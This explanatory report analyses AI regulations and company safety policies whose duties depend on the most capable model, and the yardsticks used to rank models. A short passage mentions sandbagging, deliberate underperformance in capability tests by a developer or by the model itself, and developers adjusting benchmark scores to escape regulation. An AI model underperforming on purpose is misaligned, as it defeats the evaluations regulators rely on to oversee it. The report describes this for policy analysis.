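# Identifying the most capable AI model when developers keep secrets and act strategically

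## What it means for a rule to follow the most capable model

A frontier-relative threshold, set in a law or a company's safety policy, determines which AI developers take on extra duties by comparing their models with the most capable model at the time. A developer above the threshold may have to test for dangerous capabilities, report to a government or guard the model against theft. The "frontier" is the highest level of capability that any AI model has reached by a given date. When someone builds a more capable model, the threshold rises, and a model that was above it can fall below it without any change in its own capabilities.

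Most thresholds in AI regulation so far are fixed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value and places entities above that value under more scrutiny. The quantity has mostly been training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and his successor revoked, set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold and well below the American one.

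A fixed compute threshold lets developers know early whether a rule will apply to them. They can measure training compute and estimate it before a training run begins, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law and AI, points out. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend such thresholds only as an initial filter. The threshold identifies models that need closer study, and capability tests then determine which safeguards they need. Fixed thresholds are also common in proposals for international agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, and the four that give figures would all ban training above a fixed number of FLOP, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, a thousandfold difference.

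### The moving line as a formula

A frontier-relative rule covers a model with score C if

C ≥ F − d

F is the score of the best model in the reference set, which contains the models used to determine the frontier. The drafters choose d, the distance from the frontier at which duties begin. If d is zero, the rule applies only to models that equal or beat the best one so far.

Suppose a model called Alder scores 150 on some capability index, and a law sets d at 10. In January the best model in the reference set scores 157. The line sits at 147 and the law covers Alder. In June a competitor launches a model that scores 163, the line moves to 153, and the law no longer covers Alder. Its developer has done nothing, and Alder is exactly as dangerous as it was in January. (This also gives developers a reason to watch, and perhaps to influence, when their rivals release things.)

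Drafters would naturally measure distance in training compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, call a threshold set this way "frontier-connected". In their sketch, a regulator identifies the largest training run at the start of a three-month period, and developers owe extra reporting on any model trained during that period with at least a tenth of that run's compute. Holding F constant for three months restores some of the certainty that a fixed number gives developers. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold would now be about 5 × 10²⁵. By Epoch's estimates, a new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4.5 (6.4 × 10²⁵) would be above the threshold and one trained with as much as GPT-4o (3.8 × 10²⁵) would be below it, though both exceed the European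 figure.

Distance can also be measured in time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if its performance on a broad suite of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the state of the art. They quote a similar definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which covers a general-purpose model that outperforms all others "widely deployed for at least 12 months". In effect, the line is the value F had a year ago, and d is whatever the frontier has gained since. Distance can also be a rank, as in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, which applies the label "frontier" to models that were in the top 10 by training compute when they came out. An earlier version of the page used the top 5, and nothing in the technology dictates either number or the twelve-month limit.

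These units behave differently when progress slows. If the frontier barely advances in a year, a twelve-month distance represents almost no difference in capability, and Brundage and colleagues warn that very few systems would then be in scope. A distance in compute can instead bring more models into scope. Kumar and Manning's model treats GPT-4o as the largest training run of 2024, smaller than Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest of 2023. Their median count of models within one order of magnitude of the frontier in 2024 is 31, about twice its level in later years, because developers kept building models while the largest run did not grow.

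### Why a fixed line goes out of date

Two trends spoil a fixed compute line, and they pull in opposite directions.

Epoch estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Compute is also getting cheaper, so a fixed compute threshold that once covered only a handful of leading firms comes to cover many others. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a threshold set at today's frontier will later cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

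Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats this as the main weakness of any fixed compute threshold and suggests adjusting the threshold when a model matches earlier performance with fewer resources. Epoch cites estimates of algorithmic progress between 1.8 and 5.3 times a year. At three times a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now would take roughly 10²⁵ in two years, so a new model with that capability could fall below a 10²⁶ threshold.

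A compute threshold set relative to the frontier keeps pace with the growth of training runs but makes the efficiency problem worse, because it rises with the largest runs while the compute needed for any particular dangerous capability falls. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a run that sets the record today will be a tenth the size of the largest in about seventeen months. Whether that matters depends, as Kumar and Manning say, on whether the risk comes from the absolute amount of compute used to train a model or from its position relative to the frontier. A model that can help someone make a pathogen, for example, remains dangerous after a better one exists.

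Still, there are decent reasons to think that position matters. Heim and Koessler argue that models beyond the current frontier are the most important ones for a regulator to see, since they may have unprecedented capabilities that are hard to predict. Older capabilities have had some time in the open, and the danger they pose changes as defenders catch up, though Heim and Koessler note that if society adapts too slowly, a threshold may have to stay below the frontier. Position also matters practically, because a regulator has limited staff and would like to know roughly how many models it will have to deal with.

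### How many models each kind of line catches

Kumar and Manning tried to quantify this. Epoch's database of notable models has more than 450 entries with compute estimates, and they fitted their model to the 296 from 2017 to 2023. They left out 2024 because entries arrive some months late.

Their forecast starts with the total compute available for AI. Estimated growth was 6.3 times a year from the database and 3.4 from a separate analysis of chip supply. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times the weight, a choice they admit is subjective, and got 4.1. They assumed that 40% of the total would go into training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after. The largest single run takes between 5% and 50% of that training compute. The rest of the distribution follows the historical pattern. In 2023, models that used at least a tenth as much compute as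 the largest accounted for 90% of training compute, and those that used between a hundredth and a tenth as much accounted for 8.6%. Running this forecast 1,000 times gave the ranges below, with the median first and the 90% interval in brackets.

| Year | Total above 10²⁵ FLOP by year's end | Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by year's end | New models that year within one order of magnitude of the largest run |
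|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

By the end of 2028 they expect 103 to 306 models above the European line of 10²⁵ and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. The fixed-line totals accumulate while the relative counts cover one year's releases, so the two kinds of column are not directly comparable. For 2028 releases alone, the medians imply close to 50 models above 10²⁵ and 15 near the frontier. This gap is smaller than it first appears in the table, but it is still large and widens every year.

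The numbers in the last column are steady largely because Kumar and Manning hold two things roughly constant from 2025 on: how compute spreads across models of different relative sizes, and the range for the largest run's share of the total. The historical count varied more. In their data, 7 models fell within one order of magnitude of the leader in 2020 and 19 in 2021. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published a month later, lets the number vary and forecasts a median of 11 such models in 2030, with a low scenario of 3 and a high one of 56. A relative threshold therefore probably keeps a regulator's workload within bounds, but it doesn't guarantee a particular number of models.

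Both forecasts predict that the number of models above a fixed threshold will grow, with Epoch's forecast rising faster. Epoch forecasts about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030, while Kumar and Manning's medians are 24 for 2027 and 47 for 2028. Both use the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts. The database favours well-known models, so both totals are probably too low, especially far below the frontier. Epoch also counts a base model and its later refinements as one, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1, while a law might count them separately. However, the totals could overstate how many models European rules would cover, because those rules would not reach a model available only in China.

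As far as anyone can check, the forecast has held up, but the check is weak. Kumar and Manning's model gave 23 AI models above 10²⁵ at the end of 2024, and Epoch's data showed 24. Epoch's later tally has 33, plus 22 more that Epoch believes fall below the line but cannot rule out. The tally stops in mid-2025, before Grok 4, and 33 is already within the range forecast for the end of that year. Above 10²⁶, the tally shows Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Adding Grok 4 makes three, the bottom of the forecast range, but eight models on the list have no compute figure. None of this tests the forecast for 2026.

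Models may reach the higher thresholds more slowly than the medians imply. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, reports Epoch's estimate that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 in pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. Companies had found cheaper gains in later stages and were short of chips. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, expected no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is two models above 10²⁷ by the end of 2026, with a range that includes zero.

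### Three choices inside F

The distance d is visible in the text of a rule, but someone has to settle three further matters before using F, even though F looks like a fact about the world.

A rule that follows the most capable model needs a measure for ranking models. Grok 4 has the most known training compute, but according to Transformer, evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A rule based on compute and a rule based on test results could therefore lead to different choices of frontier model. Those choices could also change at different speeds. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. GPT-4 led it for about a year after its release in 2023, but the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A regulator that updated its choice of frontier model every quarter would often find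 a new leader.

The rule must also specify its reference set, the group of models it considers. The public frontier is the highest level among models whose existence and test results are publicly known, while the true frontier also counts unreleased and classified models. The two can differ because of internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model in its own work, whether or not outsiders can use it. If Alder's competitor keeps its 163-point model in-house, a rule that follows the public frontier still covers Alder, but a rule that follows the true frontier does not, provided that the regulator knows the hidden model exists. Epoch's counts include only models that developers have announced. Epoch thinks the largest models at any given time are likely to be publicly known, but this assumes something about developers' behavior, which they can change.

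The last choice is who measures capability and how thoroughly. A model's score depends on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out the most it can do in a test. Heim and Koessler want evaluators to apply these methods as fully as possible, since a bare pretrained model can look much weaker than the product built on it. Scores can also be low because of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a capability test, arranged by the developer or produced by the model itself. Heim and Koessler note that a developer might be able to adjust a benchmark score to escape regulation without losing much real capability, whereas cutting training compute does reduce capability.

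Compute is harder to fake, but outsiders often cannot see it. Where developers publish too little, Epoch infers training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is a large error for a rule with a strict cutoff. Of the 25 models in Epoch's tally that have a compute figure, four exceed 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, one order of magnitude below Grok 4, and two more are exactly at that cutoff. Doubling or halving a few of the estimates would change which models exceed it.

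## Rules that refer to the most advanced models

The formula C ≥ F − d is one way to make a rule depend on other developers' models. Legislators, companies and researchers have written other such rules, which differ most in how a rival's stronger model affects a developer's duties. It can end them, weaken them or leave them unchanged, and the table sorts the rules by that effect. C is again the score of the developer's own model, and A is the score of the best open-weight model, meaning one whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download.

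| Kind of rule | When it binds the developer | What a stronger rival model does |
|---|---|---|
| Duty near the top | C ≥ F − d | Can end the duty |
| Restriction above the available level | C > A | Can end the restriction, but only if the rival publishes the weights |
| Competitor clause | Unless a rival has gone ahead without similar safeguards | Can weaken the duty |
| Time-lag rule | While the model is younger than a set number of months | Nothing at first, but it can raise the permitted level once the lag has passed |
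| Fixed line | C is above a set number | Nothing |

### Duties for models near the top

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to the formula. It imposes extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", who must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose ...".

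Taken literally, the definition sets d at zero. But "models" is plural, so the bar could be the best model or the weakest member of a leading group, and the definition doesn't specify the size of that group or how to rank models. The word "recorded" also leaves some doubt about whether models that developers have tested only in private count.

In practice, classification depends mostly on a compute threshold. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that exceeding this threshold is sufficient but not necessary. The European Commission can also designate a model below it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for this decision, including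 the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. The number of users doesn't measure how advanced a model is, so a popular model could remain in the class even if its rivals became far more capable.

When European legislators were negotiating the Act, a threshold of 10²⁵ came close to singling out the most advanced model. *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, a 2023 note by Bas for a Spanish-language research group on catastrophic risks, listed nine large models with compute estimates from Epoch AI, and only GPT-4 exceeded 10²⁵. Bas suggested starting at 10²⁴, which would have covered all nine, and keeping the figure out of the legislation so that the Commission could lower it as algorithms improved or raise it as regulators gained experience with existing models. Bas's reason for raising it was that regulators should gradually give less priority to models as they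 fall behind the state of the art. The final Act contains a figure but lets the Commission amend it as algorithms and hardware improve.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. With the notification, it can argue under Article 52 that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a commentary for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado describes this as showing that the model is inferior to the most advanced ones. The two descriptions are consistent because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without those capabilities cannot pose it. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines support this reading and let providers use benchmark results, including forecasts, as evidence.

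A provider can therefore cite a stronger rival model, but its duties continue unless the Commission accepts the argument. Suppose Alder, the hypothetical model that scores 150, took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If a competitor's model reaches 163, the presumption still holds because Alder's training compute has not changed. Alder's developer would have to persuade the Commission that a 13-point gap is large enough to rebut the presumption. If the Commission had designated Alder by its own decision, the developer would have to wait at least six months to request a reassessment and would need new reasons. The lead in the Epoch Capabilities Index can change hands twice in that time.

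Two earlier texts share the Act's wording but carry no legal force. For its 2023 summit on AI safety, the British government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models". At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which use almost the same definition but omit "today's". Read strictly, the British definition refers to the models of October 2023, which almost every new model from a large developer would now exceed, while the Seoul definition refers to the most advanced models at the time it is applied. The signatories promised to set risk thresholds for models that meet the Seoul definition, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

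### Restrictions that begin above what is already available

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models (models whose weights the developer has not published) if their training used more than 10²⁶ operations. It did not restrict open-weight models, and it exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. The restricted range would therefore begin higher whenever someone published a stronger open-weight model. The exemption makes sense because a foreign buyer who could not obtain the closed model could download a better one.

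This rule does not depend on F. Suppose Alder is closed and above 10²⁶, and the best open-weight model scores 140. Alder is restricted whether a closed competitor scores 163 or 200. If any developer publishes the weights of a model that scores 155, Alder's export restrictions end, even though Alder is still the same distance behind the frontier. The rule thus depends on which models developers have published, which outsiders can check far more easily than which models exist.

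The provision probably made no difference while the rule existed. The largest open-weight model known at the time was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That was well below the compute threshold, so a closed model above the threshold was unlikely to be weaker than Llama. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

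### Competitor clauses

Companies apply similar reasoning to their own safeguards. They argue that if a rival has already released something dangerous without protection, one careful developer can do little to reduce the danger alone. A competitor clause is a term in a developer's safety policy that loosens its duties for this reason.

OpenAI's rule is the most detailed. Its Preparedness Framework assigns dangerous capabilities to two levels, High and Critical, and requires safeguards for each. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI could reduce its requirements for a capability if another developer builds or releases a system at one of these levels without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm this rigorously and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective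 than the rival's. Because the rule covers systems that a rival has built but not released, OpenAI could in principle invoke it over a model that the public has never seen.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set a lower bar. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that Google's own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Google could therefore hold back if others did, even if no rival had built anything dangerous.

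Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has changed its clause the most. The clause was a footnote in the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic adopted in late 2024. Under the footnote, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

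Version 3.0 of the policy, in effect since 24 February 2026, gives the comparison with rivals a much larger role. Anthropic had earlier pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It no longer promises to do so when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. If R is the best rival's score and m is a significant lead, the commitment to hold back can bind only when

C − R ≥ m

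This is nearly the reverse of the European definition. Under the AI Act, a developer can escape its duties by falling far enough behind, while Anthropic can set aside its pause unless it has a significant lead, which it may rarely have. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as reported by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic itself judges whether a few months counts as a significant lead.

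A company's behaviour can also differ from what its policy requires. In the same essay Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model follows its developers' intentions). He called this "very substantial" given how close the competitors are. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that the delay came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. So Anthropic held back when, by its chief executive's account, no American company was far ahead. That is some evidence against reading the clause as a prediction of behaviour, though Anthropic can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes.

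California's SB 53 gives these clauses some legal effect, though none of them is law. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. A developer that weakened its safeguards under a clause already in its published framework could argue that it was complying.

### Time-lag rules

Other proposals concern how companies use their models in AI research. Developers increasingly have models write code and run experiments for the next generation of models, and a strong enough model could make that cycle very fast. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed in *How to pace the US frontier* that only AIs "trained at least 9 months ago" be allowed to conduct or assist AI research.

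The nine-month limit is one of four options in the proposal. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. Another would reserve most of a company's computing power for outside customers and openly published safety research, for example 70% for customers and 25% for research. The group advises governments to choose either this option or the nine-month limit. In the long term, it prefers to cap the risk each company may create, as estimated by independent assessors, but this would take longer to prepare and depend on subjective judgments.

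An auditor can apply the nine-month limit without ranking models, but needs to know when a model finished training and whether a company is using it for AI research. Nine months is the group's guess. The starting point also matters, because developers keep adjusting models after the main training run. The proposal elsewhere refers to models that "finished training" at least nine months ago, which could mean that every substantial update restarts the nine-month period.

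Under this rule, a rival's breakthrough has no immediate effect on a developer and doesn't make the developer's own newest model usable any sooner. But the limit as worded covers any AI, including one rented from a competitor. If the competitor sells access to its 163-point model, Alder's developer could use that model in its research nine months after the model's training ended, unless the competitor's terms of service forbid it. If the competitor keeps the model to itself, only the competitor benefits when the nine months are over.

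As with the twelve-month definitions of frontier AI, the gap in capability depends on the speed of progress. A nine-month gap is 9 points if the frontier advances 12 points a year, and 30 points if it advances 40. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage because the limit has its largest effect when AI is improving fastest, which the group considers the most dangerous situation. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the limit too, because on their view it would do little harm. The public would also probably get a model before its developer could use it for research, rather than the developer keeping its best system to itself.

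Enforcement is harder than checking dates in a log because auditors would have to decide when a model is conducting or assisting AI research, and much ordinary programming at an AI company could qualify. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible after some trial and error. It would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if companies exploited them. The group also offers an alternative, which it considers more complicated, that restricts AI research to models below a certain score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That limit would stay the same as rivals progressed unless the government raised it.

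### Fixed lines in American law

American statutes use fixed thresholds rather than comparisons with rival models. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model that can serve many uses) whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest rules apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, as Maldonado describes. New York's RAISE Act originally paired a similar threshold with a minimum compute cost of $100 million and covered distilled models, which developers train on a larger model's outputs. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, would put the definition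 into federal law.

Under all of these, a competitor's new model does not change whether Alder is covered. If Alder's training used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the law will still cover it in 2030 even if a hundred models are better by then. Because California's strictest rules have a revenue threshold, a start-up could train the most capable model in the world and still avoid them until its sales grew.

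California legislators did consider a test based on performance. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes two alternative criteria in the version of SB 1047 that passed the state Senate, a broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have covered a model if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or if it used enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform at least as well on common benchmarks as a model trained above 10²⁶ "in 2024". The second criterion resembles a frontier-relative threshold, but its reference point is fixed at 2024, so the required performance would not have risen as the frontier advanced.

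The final version of the bill replaced this performance test with a minimum training cost of $100 million. The test would have added efficient models that fell below the compute threshold. The cost minimum instead excluded models that met the threshold but cost less than $100 million to train, and it would have excluded more as computing became cheaper. Only new legislation could have changed the minimum, because it was written into the statute, whereas a state agency could have revised the compute threshold from 2027.

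Whether a fixed threshold stays near the frontier depends largely on who can change it and how quickly. Agencies can generally update their rules faster than legislatures can amend statutes, though courts have more grounds to strike down a regulation than a statute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 let the Commerce Department replace its 10²⁶-operation threshold and told it to update the criteria regularly. SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it current. That would make the threshold easier to update but wouldn't necessarily tie it to the best model.

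### Amodei's speed limit

The most recent proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), combines several of these approaches. Published on 30 November 2026, it gives "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation" with five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and the government could block their release or internal use. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to its systems. The other two principles would limit how fast AI improves itself and moderate the pace of the industry as a whole.

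The speed limit is a waiting period during which a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" could not help to improve future frontier models, according to the passage quoted in Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. In a longer version of the passage, published by the Turkish magazine Ekonomist in *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, the wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it considerably.

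The wait lasts a fixed number of days regardless of what rivals do, but its trigger is relative. A model has to be significantly better than something, and the quoted passage does not specify what. Suppose Alder scores 150, a competitor's model scores 163, and Alder's developer trains a successor that scores 165. Compared with Alder, the successor is a large advance and would have to wait. Compared with the best model in the industry, it is barely an advance, and the developer could use it at once. Only on the second reading can a stronger rival model release a developer from the waiting period, much as it can release one from a duty that applies to models near the top.

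Anthropic's own practice has the same ambiguity. The company will wait 14 days after training a new model before using it for research on improving future ones. The Straits Times, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, says the wait applies to any new frontier model. Lotz and Constantin both limit it to a model that advances the frontier, which is probably right, since Lotz quotes "advances the frontier" as Amodei's phrase. If "the frontier" means the best model from any company, Anthropic would not have to wait when its new model only caught up with a competitor's.

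These periods are also much shorter than the AI Futures Project's nine months. If American developers are a few months apart, a leader would seldom lose its position by waiting 14 days, but it might by waiting 60 to 90. Under a nine-month limit, a company would often have to do its research with models older and weaker than the ones its competitors were already selling. The nine-month limit also applies to every model, whereas Amodei's waiting period applies only to large advances.

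Amodei's last principle is closer to a fixed threshold. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that he wants the government to block new models that "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This kind of threshold would still apply to a developer if a rival had passed it first. But Amodei also wants legislation to moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry, and a limit on that rate has to be measured from the industry's current capabilities. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Competitors cannot raise human ability by releasing a model, although the word "evolving" allows the limits to change. Altman and Brockman also singled out perplexity,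 a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a tool for monitoring progress.

None of this is yet a bill. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 and have promised legislation, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever they passed. A federal law that followed Amodei's outline would probably add to the state rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and endorses Amodei's view that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and leave states free to go further in most areas. A developer could then be exempt from a federal waiting period because a rival had overtaken it, but still have to meet every requirement that California imposes at 10²⁶ operations.

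## Yardsticks for ranking models

To show that a rival has overtaken it, a developer needs a yardstick, the quantity that a rule uses to rank models. Governments have mostly chosen training compute. Researchers who follow AI progress rely more on test results, which they combine into a single index or convert into the length of task a model can handle. Companies run separate tests for dangerous skills such as hacking. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed perplexity as another yardstick. These measures often put different models first, and they differ even more on the size of the lead, which a rule of the form C ≥ F − d also depends on.

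### Training compute

A developer can calculate training compute from its hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed the chips reached. For example, if a company runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and averages 35% of the peak, the run takes about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just over California's threshold. Outsiders who know the model's size can instead use a rule of thumb, which multiplies six operations by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

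Neither calculation involves testing the model, so nobody can lower the figure by testing it badly. But the figure doesn't measure how well the developer used the compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, who thinks that much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from gains in compute efficiency. At the rates of algorithmic progress that Epoch AI cites, a year of better methods has the same effect as using about two to five times more compute, so a new model trained with half the compute of last year's leader could easily be better.

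Compute figures are also much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, as a member of Epoch AI noted in reply to a reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. These are the models for which a ranking most needs the data. Compute can separate a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP from one trained with 10²³, but it can't reliably order the top five.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

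The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) ranks models by their test results. A plain average won't do, because few models have taken the same tests and benchmarks wear out: once all the leading models score near 100%, the benchmark no longer separates them. Epoch AI therefore borrowed item response theory from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the score to expect from a model on a benchmark is

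expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise with capability around that point.

Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on it. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs only about 13. If the hypothetical Alder's score of 150 is on Epoch's index, Alder should get 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Its competitor at 163 should get about 80% and 98%, and a model at 167 about 85% and 99%. At the top of the range, a four-point lead on the index produces a gap of nearly five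 percentage points on WeirdML but barely more than one on ARC-AGI, where noise could hide it.

Epoch fits C, D and α together using only benchmark scores, without compute, release date or developer. The fit is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each number, and Epoch publishes the mean with a 90% interval. A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after normalisation. A model with no published results, from its developer or anyone else, therefore has no ECI. A model so strong that it scored close to the maximum on every test it took would have none either.

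The scale is arbitrary. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other model's interval is relative to those two. Epoch has put GPT-4 at 125.8 and, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra at 167, the highest value at the time. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have come out since. Epoch warns that it refits the whole index as results arrive, so a model's value can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. OpenAI's o1, for example, scored 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. Such shifts are harmless in a chart, but under a law with a hard cutoff, Alder could gain or lose duties because Epoch added a benchmark for other models.

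Shifts of that size matter more when leads are short. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay was about seven weeks. The frontier rose 17 points in the thirteen months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, it rises about two points in seven weeks.

There is a deeper limitation in the formula. It has one capability number per model, so it predicts that the model with the higher C will do better on every benchmark. Real models don't line up like this, as the scores in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* show:

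| Benchmark | Anthropic | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 69.9% (Fable 5.2) | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% (Fable 5.2) | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific work) | 74.6% (Mythos 5.2) | 68.1% | 64.8% |

Carbon ranks last on coding and science but first on business workflows. No single C can reproduce that pattern, so the fit has to treat part of it as noise. Epoch's separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity help, but a rule that used them would have a separate frontier for each. Epoch also cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its field. A model built only for hacking could score well below the line and still be the one a regulator most wants to examine.

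Developers can also tune models to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the frontier than they are. Some scores come from developers' own reports, so Epoch adds its own test runs and independent leaderboards to offset cherry-picking. Others can apply the method to different data and get different results. Anthropic keeps a version of the index that draws on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Epoch calls the work behind the index "just an early attempt". The index is still probably the best public measure of broad progress over several years, but it is much weaker for naming a single leader in a given month.

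### Time horizons

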